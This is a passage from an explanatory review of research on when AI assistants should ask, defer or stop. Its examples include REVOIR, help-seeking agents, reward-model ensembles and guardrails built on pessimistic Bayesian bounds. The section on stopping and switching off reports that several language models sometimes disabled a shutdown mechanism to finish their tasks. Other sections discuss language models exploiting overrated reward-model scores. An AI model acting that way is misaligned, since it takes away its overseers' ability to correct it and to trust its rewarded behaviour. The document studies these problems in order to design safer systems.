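The calculation changes if the user can correct the system after it acts. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, "Gwenn" is right 80 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent, she says she meant the remake, which lowers the value by 0.1, and the second answer is right. The expected value of answering at once is now 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, which is higher than that of asking. If a wrong answer itself lowers the value by a further 1, perhaps because she reads it out live on the radio, the expected value of answering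 at once falls to 0.78.

| Situation (a question or correction costs 0.1) | Act now | Ask first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.8 and 0.2, no corrections | 0.80 | 0.90 | Ask |
| Weights 0.95 and 0.05, no corrections | 0.95 | 0.90 | Act |
| Weights 0.8 and 0.2, she can correct | 0.98 | 0.90 | Act |
| The same, but a wrong answer costs her 1 | 0.78 | 0.90 | Ask |

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can pass over a question that is useful only in combination with a second one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this among its limitations.

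### Results on ambiguous questions

The researchers first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each listed with its possible meanings and a reference answer for every meaning. GPT-4o-mini played a user who had one of the meanings in mind, and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the results with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, as the assistant. "Clarifications" counts both the assistant's questions and the user's corrections.

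| Method | Clarifications, no corrections allowed | Score | Clarifications, corrections allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |
| Prompted to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR, shortest word limits | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, longest word limits | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Same belief, questions chosen by information gain, longest limits | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
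| Same belief, asks until sure enough | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Shown the right answer in advance | 0 | 0.619 | – | – |

The scores are close together, and REVOIR's advantage over the prompted model is mainly that it reaches about the same quality with fewer interruptions. With the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it also gave better answers than the prompted versions when the user could not correct them. The explicit belief alone does not explain the gains, because the system that kept asking questions until it was sure enough used the same kind of belief and scored below the prompted model, which had no explicit belief.

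With the longer word limits, REVOIR used fewer clarifications in total when the user could correct it, while the other methods used more. With the shortest limits, its questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections brought its total clarifications slightly above the total without corrections. The system had calculated from the same rule that a wrong first answer was often preferable to a question.

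Increasing an ordinary model's reasoning effort did not produce the same behaviour. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the prompted GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting it asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve steadily. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. The researchers infer that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether the user meant something else. The prompt also told the models to ask only when a question would help substantially, so models that reason longer may ask less partly because they follow that instruction more strictly.

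When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered immediately with more than minimal reasoning, it beat every method that asked questions, including REVOIR. Its answers were long and covered several interpretations of the question. For the Santa question, it listed four versions of the story and the actor in each. In the worked example, a reply that names both actors might be worth 0.95 under either intent, more than the 0.9 for asking. REVOIR's rule would also choose such a reply if the language model drafted it. But the judge did not deduct points for length, so the scores did not reflect the extra time it takes to read these answers.

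### Results on household tasks

The other test was ADAPT, a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. An assistant prepares breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and is scored on the percentage of those preferences it satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before cooking, which puts it at a disadvantage against systems that can ask questions while cooking.

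| Method (Llama 3.1 70B) | Preferences satisfied, known users | Preferences satisfied, new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Prompted to reason, then ask or act | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without example users | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR with example users | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
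| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR did better than the fine-tuned assistant while asking about a fifth as many questions and without training for the task. The results for new users give the fairer comparison, because for a known user, REVOIR's prompt included that user's own preferences among the examples, although it did not identify which example was hers.

The form of the belief made a large difference. In one version, the language model wrote six complete profiles of the user and the system weighted them. In the version shown in the table, the model wrote 16 separate yes-or-no preferences and the system gave each its own probability, which allows 65,536 combinations instead of six. Without example users, the version with profiles satisfied only 33 to 36 per cent of preferences, no better than the prompted model, while the version with separate preferences satisfied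 49 to 52 per cent. AssistanceZero uses the same approach when it predicts the block at each location separately.

The penalty per question was only 0.0005, so 20 more questions would have lowered the score by as much as a one-percentage-point drop in satisfied preferences. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions because its simulated answers showed nothing more to gain. It may have stopped too soon, since an assistant that knew the preferences did seven to ten points better. But the assistant that always asked used 22 questions and scored lower than REVOIR, so more answers might not have helped the planner.

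### Whether the weights measure uncertainty

An intent that the language model does not propose has a weight of zero. If the user has the 1973 television version in mind and the list contains only the two cinema films, the weights on those two still add up to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues partly fix this by having the model write a new list each turn. If the system asks which film the user means and she says "the TV one", the next list can include it. An exact Bayesian with a fixed list could never recover in this way. But the system asks only if the listed intents call for different replies. If it is already 95 per cent sure of the 1947 film, or if every intent on the list has the same best reply, it acts without asking, and the missing intent has no chance to be added. A designer could reserve some weight for "none of these" but would still have to specify how bad each action would be for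 a user whose wish nobody has described.

The ratings are also unlike likelihoods. Under the instructions for the question-answering test, a 10 means that what the user has said strongly fits the intent, a 5 that it is neutral, and a 0 that it contradicts the intent. If one intent gets 10 and the other four get 5, the favoured intent has a weight of only 10/30, or about 0.33. More evidence of the same kind can't raise that weight because the scale stops at 10, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply the odds again with each new observation. A single rating of 0 removes an intent entirely, even if the user merely misspoke. Because the ratings measure only fit, a rare intent and a common one that fit equally well get the same weight.

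On the household tasks, some versions of REVOIR instead treated ratings as changes in log-probability and added them up from turn to turn, which is closer to Bayes' rule. These did not do consistently better than versions that re-rated the whole conversation each turn. The researchers measured answer quality and the number of questions, and an assistant can do well on both with poor probabilities as long as it ranks its options correctly. To check the probabilities directly, one could collect many cases in which the system gave an intent a weight of 0.8 and count how often the user really had that intent.

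Poor probabilities can make a worthless question look useful. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Their proof requires the belief to stay the same on average over the possible answers. Falck and colleagues tested several language models that failed this condition, called the martingale property. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the user would give the same vague answer under either intent. The language model might still rate the 1947 film slightly higher after reading the answer, moving the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. The system would then value the question at 0.9 minus the penalty for asking. If the penalty were 0.05, it would ask, even though the user's reply could not improve its answer.

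REVOIR uses ratings because typos and length affect the probabilities that a language model gives to descriptions of what a user wants. CLIPS reads probabilities directly from the language model, but it scores the same utterance under every possible command, so the effect of length mostly cancels out. Tan and colleagues also chose language models without chat training because their probabilities are more spread out.

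### One model in several roles

In REVOIR, the same language model proposes the intents, rates them, simulates the user's answers and evaluates its own drafts. If it misinterprets a phrase, it will probably do so in all four roles, so the system won't be able to detect the error from disagreement between them. Ordinary code compares the values in step 5, but the model produces all of them, which limits how much the code can protect the user from the model's mistakes.

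The tests differ in how much they reveal about this. On the ambiguous questions, GPT-4o-mini played the user and other models played the assistant, with different prompts, so REVOIR had to predict the answers of a model unlike itself. On the household tasks, Llama 3.1 70B played both the user and every part of the assistant, to match earlier work on the same benchmark. An assistant should be able to predict a copy of itself more easily than a person. Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulated user determined whether their trained assistant was any better with real people, so the figures of 56 and 59 per cent may not carry over to real users.

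The researchers tested REVOIR with an unhelpful user, who replied to one clarifying question in five with something like "just go with your best guess". REVOIR's model of the user did not include this behaviour. With both Llama models, it still gave the best answers of the methods compared when the user could not correct it. In the worked example, a user like this reduces the value of asking from 0.9 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.86, so asking is still better than answering at once. If she gave such replies to more than half of the questions, asking would be worse, but REVOIR would still calculate that it was better.

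As a check on the simulated user, nine annotators read logged conversations and said whether they would have been satisfied with the final answer. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. However, they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, and it accepted 7 of the 15 answers they would have rejected.

An assistant that relies on corrections has a problem when the user doesn't notice a wrong answer. Someone who asks who played Santa presumably doesn't know, so she may not realize that "Edmund Gwenn" belongs to the wrong film. If she catches only half of the wrong answers, answering at once is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.89, slightly less than the value of asking. The annotators could judge the answers because the researchers had shown them the intended meaning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that REVOIR still needs testing with real users.

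### Stopping and switching off

None of these tests includes an off switch or an action that does lasting damage. The worst that REVOIR could do was to give a useless answer or a breakfast that met none of the user's preferences. Its rule does have a close connection to the off-switch game, though. Suppose the question is "Shall I go ahead?" and the user will refuse exactly when the action would harm her. In the notation of that game, asking then beats the better of acting and doing nothing by

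min(P, N) − cost of asking,

where P is the action's expected benefit and N its expected harm. In the example with P = 9 and N = 5, the assistant would ask for permission as long as that cost less than 5. With an exact belief, this gives the off-switch result with a fee attached, and the assistant skips the question when the expected harm is smaller than the fee. If the language model proposes no intent under which the action is harmful, N is zero and any fee at all is too much.

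Asking before acting is also different from obeying an order to stop, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats them as two problems. The paper proves that a machine assisting an imperfectly rational person stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants. This supports the general design of OPEN, CLIPS and REVOIR, although modeling uncertainty doesn't guarantee supervision. For shutdown, the paper requires a machine that turns off when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its job well.

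REVOIR would treat "stop" as another message giving evidence of the user's intent. The language model would rate each intent against it, and the system would continue if continuing still had the highest expected value. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose ranking a shutdown instruction strictly above every other task, so that no expected benefit could outweigh it. They cite an experiment in which several leading language models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. A comparable test for REVOIR would have the user order it to stop halfway through a task, when the system is nearly certain of what she wants and expects to finish the task well.

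## Whether a network's uncertainty is reliable enough to make it defer

As in the folder example, an overconfident assistant calculates that it has little to gain by checking with its user. Deference that comes from uncertainty therefore protects people only if the network is uncertain when it is wrong.

### Uncertainty that more training would remove

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be removed by more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains however much data a network sees. After a million flips of a fair coin, a network has almost no epistemic uncertainty about the coin but still can't predict the next flip.

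For an assistant, it matters which data could remove the uncertainty. Suppose a network assigns 0.7 to a brick house and 0.3 to a wooden one after an ambiguous opening. Those probabilities may exactly match the training games, in which case more training games would not change them, but asking the user one question would reveal which house they want. This is the kind of uncertainty that makes an exact solver ask. When a user wants something that no training game contained, the network can be confidently wrong. The signal to defer then has to come from epistemic uncertainty about the network itself, which indicates that it has seen too few such users for its belief to be reliable.

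Engineers use several measures to estimate when a network is uncertain enough to defer. The one that takes the least compute is the entropy of the output, −Σ p log p, which is 0.69 for two equally likely options and 0.06 for a 99:1 split. Entropy can be lower on an unfamiliar input than on an ordinary one. Many networks compute a score and convert it into a probability by 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 1 gives 73 per cent. If an unfamiliar input has the same feature ten times as strongly, the score may be 10 and the probability 99.995 per cent, even though the training data provides less evidence about this input than about the ordinary one.

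An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, and disagreement between its members is a second estimate. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, measure it as

(1/N) Σ_i Σ_a p_i(a) log( p_i(a) / p̄(a) ),

where p_i(a) is the probability that member i gives to action a and p̄ is the average over all N members. If one member gives two actions 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the disagreement is 0.37. If both members say 0.5 and 0.5, it is zero. The averaged output is the same in both cases, so its entropy could not tell them apart. Disagreement can be low on an unfamiliar input because the members learned the same thing from the same data.

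A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, which takes too much computation for most purposes. Monte Carlo dropout approximates one by running a single trained network many times, randomly switching off different units in each run, and treating the runs as an ensemble. But all the runs share the same trained weights, so if those weights make the output insensitive to some part of the input, every run will probably be insensitive to it too.

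The remaining approach measures how far a new input lies from the training inputs, but the result depends on the space used to measure distance. A small but important object hardly changes the distance in raw pixels, and it doesn't change the distance in the network's own features if the network never learned to represent it.

### An agent that asked too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several of these signals on the CoinRun agent, which learns to run to the end of a level instead of fetching the coin. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right and a second, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that step. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved.

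Five of the signals came from the agent's output: the probability of its most likely action and the raw score behind it, the same two values for the action it drew, and the entropy. The researchers recorded each signal in training levels and used its percentiles as thresholds. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asked whenever its top probability was lower than in 80 per cent of training steps.

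With that threshold, the agent also asked on about 20 per cent of steps in the test levels, and the rates for the other percentiles matched just as closely. The agent's output was therefore about as uncertain overall with the coin moved as with the coin in its usual place, although it was now pursuing the wrong goal.

Asking for help still improved results with all five signals, even when the agent asked rarely, and the signals worked about equally well. But the agent asked mostly when it reached the far wall, where the coin used to be. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. In a game, asking late wastes some time, but an assistant that asks only after its plan has failed may already have done something it can't undo.

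Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which trains another network to map ordinary inputs into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. On raw images, the detector barely beat the output signals, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels, but it did clearly better on the agent's internal features.

Asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, beat all five output signals and roughly matched the detector. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come early enough to be useful. If ten steps near the coin matter and the agent asks on 10 per cent of steps, it has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of asking at least once during those ten. The better version of the detector also spread its requests over the level, and the researchers found no link between those requests and the appearance of the coin. Its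 advantage over the output signals may therefore have come from timing rather than from detecting anything unusual.

To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two more networks on the test levels to choose, at each step, between the agent's action and the mentor's. One received the raw image and the other only the agent's internal features. Both did far better than every earlier method, and better than the mentor playing alone, but they deferred to the mentor in different places.

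| What the network saw | Asked when the coin was visible | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The network that saw only the agent's features requested help near ledges, where the coin often lay in these levels. It apparently could not locate the coin, even though training gave it an incentive to do so. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. This is indirect evidence from a single agent, but it fits the earlier finding that the CoinRun critic gave the end wall a high value whether or not a coin was in view.

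If a network gives two inputs the same features, every score computed from those features is the same for both. The coin and the wall were always together during training, so distinguishing the coin earned the agent no extra reward, and a feature that training never rewarded cannot raise the agent's uncertainty later. Suppose an assistant's training games include requests to delete files, and every file has a backup. Whether a backup exists never affects the reward, so the assistant may not represent it. If it doesn't, a request to delete the only copy of a thesis will look familiar.

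This problem should be smaller in a language model, because predicting text rewards it for representing many things that its later training as an assistant gives it no reason to represent. But the model may still fail to use what it represents when it estimates harm.

### Asking for help in other environments

CoinRun might be an unrepresentative case. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. At each step, a policy decided whether the agent or an expert should act, so control could return to the agent. The researchers penalized use of the expert, varying the size of the penalty, and the agent had no access to the expert until the test.

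No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a preset rate, was again among the strongest. In 10 of the 19 environments, signals from the agent's output did significantly better than Deep SVDD, the opposite of what happened in CoinRun. An engineer therefore can't rely on a signal just because it worked in another environment.

Since the expert was unavailable, Danesh and colleagues set thresholds by having a weakened copy of the agent ask the agent for help on training tasks. Thresholds set under the true test conditions did little better in most environments. The simple form of the rules was a larger limitation. In 10 environments, a neural network trained on the test conditions to decide when to ask did substantially better than the best of the other methods. In 15 environments, such networks also did better with the raw input than with only the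 agent's features or output probabilities. The researchers infer that agents trained only to do a task alone don't acquire uncertainty information that is helpful and easy to extract.

*When to ASK* replaces the mentor with a language model. In its game, an agent must cross a grid representing a frozen lake without stepping into a hole. Monteiro and colleagues estimate uncertainty by running the agent's network 100 times with dropout. If the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the language model receives a description of the nearby squares and the agent's proposed move, then chooses the move. That sum equals the entropy of the averaged output, so the rule does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty, although the dropout runs make it possible to do so.

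On new maps of the same size as the training maps, help from a language model made no consistent difference. On 8 × 8 maps, the agent reached the goal 79 per cent of the time alone and between 71 and 79 per cent with help, depending on the model. The agent consulted the 32-billion-weight model on 43 per cent of steps, but this changed none of its moves, so it still failed on about a fifth of the maps. Asking for help when uncertain doesn't correct a mistake if the helper chooses the same wrong move.

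The system appeared to do much better when the agent had trained on 8 × 8 maps and moved to smaller ones. The agent alone almost never reached the goal, but with the 32-billion-weight model it succeeded 95 per cent of the time on 4 × 4 maps and 58 per cent on 7 × 7 maps. In all these tests, however, the agent's uncertainty was above the threshold on every step, so the language model was in effect choosing every move after seeing the agent's suggestion. High uncertainty was appropriate for an agent that nearly always failed, but the tests can't show that the signal separates good moves from bad ones, since a low enough threshold would also send every step to the language model.

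### Reward models that agree on a mistake

In these games, the agent meets unfamiliar inputs by accident. Optimization can also lead an agent to inputs on which an estimate is wrong. This happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the language model's score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict raters' preferences. The language model tends to drift towards replies that the reward model overrates. Eventually its score keeps rising while the real quality of its replies falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

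An ensemble of reward models is a crude version of a belief over θ, in which each member is one candidate for what people want. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether disagreement between five such models could restrain a language model. They used a much larger reward model, with 7 billion weights, in place of a human so that they would know the true reward. The five smaller models learned from its choices between pairs of replies. They started from the same pretrained network and trained on identical data, and differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order of the examples.

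The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented replies, with the third rule subtracting half the variance.

| Reply | True worth | Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One model overrates it | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 15 | 7 | 5 | −1 |
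| All models overrate it | 2 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean ranks the second reply above the first, while the two cautious rules rank the first, which is the good one, above the second. All three rules rank the third reply highest.

In one experiment, the language model wrote up to 12,500 replies to a prompt and the ensemble picked the best. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, and quality ended up about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model. The improvement was about 75 per cent when the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters. Averaging the ensemble's scores did lead to overoptimization on the mislabelled data. When the researchers trained the language model with PPO instead, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a small penalty for drifting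 from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

These results are good evidence that ensembles protect against errors that differ from one member to the next, and mislabelling of this kind probably produces many such errors. But human raters also make consistent mistakes. If they tend to prefer long, confident replies, all five models will learn that preference from the same data, and their agreement will look like knowledge. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single reward model with three output heads performed about as well as three separate reward models. Ensembles can therefore use less compute, but the result may also mean that separate copies of a pretrained network add little variety beyond their last layer.

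An assistant that used such an ensemble to decide whether to wait for a human who could switch it off would have a reason to wait only if at least one member expected harm. If all five members were in the position of the third row, N would be 0, and the assistant would proceed with an action that its training had selected because all the members overrate it.

### Training a robot to notice that it needs help

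If raw uncertainty is a poor guide, engineers can train a second network to interpret it. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) did this for a robot model that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "lift the carrot", into arm movements encoded as tokens. For each token, they recorded the entropy, the negative log-probability and separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They then trained a small transformer to predict from the sequences of these values whether the robot needed help.

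Some versions learned from a person's judgement of every step, and others only from whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers compared both with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold on a single uncertainty score so that the robot misses no more than a chosen share, here 20 per cent, of the cases where it needs help. The table compares the triggers with the step-by-step human judgements, first in familiar arrangements and then with moved or unseen objects.

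| Help trigger | Needed help it requested, familiar | Requests that were needed, familiar | Needed help it requested, new | Requests that were needed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from every step | 78% | 80% | 43% | 73% |
| Learned from outcomes | 19% | 85% | 10% | 71% |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 82% | 32% | 75% | 45% |

The trigger that learned from every step performed best in familiar arrangements, but in new ones it missed more than half of the cases where the robot needed help. The conformal threshold missed 18 per cent of these cases in familiar arrangements, which was within its limit, and 25 per cent in new ones. Its guarantee holds only if the test cases come from the same distribution as the data used to set the threshold. It caught most cases largely by asking for help all the time, and its overall accuracy was close to chance.

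More varied training data helped in a harder test, which used a differently trained copy of the robot model in a simulator. A trigger trained only on familiar arrangements flagged 39 per cent of the failed attempts, one trained on both familiar and new arrangements flagged 72 per cent, and one trained in the simulator itself flagged 91 per cent. A learned trigger can thus carry over to new conditions to some extent, but it has to be trained on collected failures, which is unattractive when those failures are irreversible.

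Calibration has the same limit as the conformal guarantee. A network is calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns 90 per cent probability, 90 per cent are right. Suppose a language model meets this standard on ordinary requests, which make up 99 per cent of the total, but is right only 20 per cent of the time when it is equally confident about unusual ones. Overall, 89.3 per cent of its 90 per cent answers are right, so it would pass most calibration tests despite being overconfident on the unusual requests, where an off switch is most useful.

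### A guarantee from asking for help

None of these signals comes with a proof that it will be high when danger is near. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that an agent can avoid irreparable harm nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, provided that similar situations call for similar caution. (The third author is Stuart Russell.)

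At each step t, their agent sees an input x and either acts or asks the mentor and copies her action. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe on that step, so the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of the payoffs. The agent never observes a payoff. Writing π_m(x) for the mentor's action on input x, the assumption, called local generalization, is

|μ_t(x, π_m(x)) − μ_t(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

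for some constant L. An agent facing x therefore loses little by doing what the mentor recommended for a similar input x′. If L is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, the borrowed action adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, for any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero, there are cases where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe although the mentor never would. The mentor's best action might switch unpredictably between many small regions of the input space, so that advice in one region reveals nothing about the next. Plaut and colleagues therefore also require that the mentor's policy belong to a known class that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. For some classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in one place.

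The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. On randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of the candidates whose actions differ from her answer. On the other steps, it draws a candidate according to the weights. It takes the candidate's action if the mentor has recommended that action for some input within a fixed distance of the current one, and otherwise it asks her. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be.

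Over T steps with inputs described by n numbers, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

shortfall behind the mentor: T^(−1/(2n+1))

number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

The shortfall is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The shortfall and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both go to zero as T grows, but the speed depends heavily on n. The table gives these expressions for a million steps.

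| Numbers describing each input (n) | Shortfall term | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% |

These are worst-case rates, and an agent might do much better if its inputs vary in only a few ways. But with n = 10, the shortfall term takes 10⁴² steps to fall to 0.01, and networks commonly represent an input with hundreds or thousands of numbers.

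The result is also relative to the mentor. If she would almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, the agent's chance of avoiding one can't be much lower than hers, whatever it does. In their ICML paper, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) measured the difference between the logarithms of the two chances, so an agent with half the mentor's chance falls equally short whether hers is 0.9 or 0.001.

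In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to agents that must also earn reward in a world that never resets. They keep the local-generalization assumption and note that, to avoid asking for help too often, the agent must accurately recognise unfamiliar situations.

The algorithm uses the inputs only to compute the distance to the nearest earlier advice, and the 2024 paper suggests that an out-of-distribution detector could supply this distance. The proof then needs local generalization to hold for the detector's distance. Neither paper appears to test a learned distance, but the CoinRun study suggests how one could fail. Suppose a network gives the same features to a file with a backup and a file without one, so the distance between them is zero. If the mentor advised deleting the first file, the inequality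 requires deleting the second to be exactly as safe, which is false for every value of L. The agent deletes the only copy without asking because it finds earlier advice at distance zero, and the guarantee does not cover this case.

A measure can also be too sensitive. On raw images, every new background may count as a new situation, and the agent would ask so often that it would be of little use. A designer who is unsure of her measure would still do better to make it too sensitive than not sensitive enough, because failing to ask can lead to the loss of something irreplaceable, which is worse than wasting the mentor's time.

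With a sound measure, this rule for asking has an advantage over the one in the off-switch game. A machine that weighs expected values stops waiting once it is confident in its belief about the user, even if that belief is wrong. The agent in the theorem asks because nobody has given it advice for a similar case, and it still has that reason to ask when it is confident.

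## Designs that keep the uncertainty and the decision rule outside the network

In the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, training can distort the measure of distance but can't change the rule for asking, which is ordinary code. This suggests a general reply to the objection that a network may not learn its objective. Engineers could train networks only to predict, and keep the belief and the choice of action in a short program that people can read. Russell has similarly called for systems built from well-understood parts, although these designs still use trained networks for some parts.

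The designs share an outline:

1. A network receives a situation and a possible action, and outputs a prediction, such as the probability of harm under one hypothesis about what the user wants.
2. A program keeps a weight for every hypothesis and updates the weights as evidence arrives.
3. The program combines the predictions into a value or a risk for each action.
4. A fixed rule decides whether to act, ask a person or refuse.

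REVOIR roughly follows this design, with a language model also supplying the hypotheses. It averages over them, which can hide a small chance of disaster. Several proposals by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Yoshua Bengio instead rely on the worst hypothesis that is still plausible.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent with a belief over world-models, which are programs that predict the next observation and reward from the history and the chosen action. Because every world-model predicts rewards, the belief covers uncertainty about the objective as well as the world. At each step, the agent collects the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds β, a number the designer sets. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those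 models.

In the following invented example, the agent has three world-models and two possible actions.

| World-model | Weight | Value of the bold action | Value of the cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Weighted average | | 0.83 | 0.50 |

An agent that maximizes the average takes the bold action. So does a pessimistic agent with β = 0.9, because A and B together exceed 0.9 and the bold action is worth at least 0.8 under both. With β = 0.96, the agent must also include C, under which the bold action is worth nothing, so it takes the cautious action.

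The main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For an event E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own initiative is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w_E.

Here w_E is the prior weight of an altered copy of the true world-model. The copy predicts a reward of zero forever after E happens, but until then it makes the same predictions as the original, so no evidence can favour the original over the copy. If β is high enough, the copy therefore stays among the models the agent considers, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses something else or, if every option has a worst-case value of zero, lets a human mentor choose.

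The designers do not have to think of E in advance, as they would have to think of the missing goal C to help the user who wants it. The agent's belief covers every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, so it contains an altered copy for every event that a program can recognise within similar limits. However, each copy has a tiny weight. If w_E is 0.001, the bound is negative at β = 0.95 and guarantees nothing. A 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99999.

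The proof assumes that the true world-model is on the list, that real rewards never fall below some positive number, and that the agent computes its belief exactly. It doesn't guarantee that a disaster won't happen a second time. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it defers to her falls to zero, but they can't bound how long either takes. They describe the agent as tractable only when the class of models is very simple.

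### Bounding the probability of harm

The same idea can serve as a check on another agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider a guardrail, a program that blocks a proposed action if the risk of harm is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world. A vote can go wrong if that person is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one.

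Members of the committee are not equally credible, so the guardrail ranks theories by their probability given the data. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The central inequality is

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory that the guardrail keeps.

If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, this holds for every action at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The data need not be independent, but the true theory must have some prior weight. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5 per cent, and its theories are these:

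| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 90% |

The average risk is 3.1 per cent, so a guardrail that uses the average lets the action through. With α = 0.01, the guardrail keeps all four theories, estimates the risk at 90 per cent and blocks the action. With α = 0.05, it drops theory 4, estimates the risk at 2 per cent and lets the action through. If theory 4 were true and had started with a weight of 0.02, a designer who accepted a 5 per cent chance of failure would need α below 0.001.

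For independent data, a simpler bound uses only the theory with the highest product of weight and harm, which is theory 4 in the table. This bound holds once there is enough data, but the proof doesn't establish how much is enough.

Bengio's group tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features and paid, on average, one point for each feature that also appeared on a hidden list. A payout above a set level made the machine explode, representing cases where profit conflicts with safety. There were only 1,024 possible lists, so the program could calculate the probability of each one exactly.

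With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. The experiment illustrates the tradeoff between safety and usefulness, but it doesn't show that the cautious rule improves on averaging.

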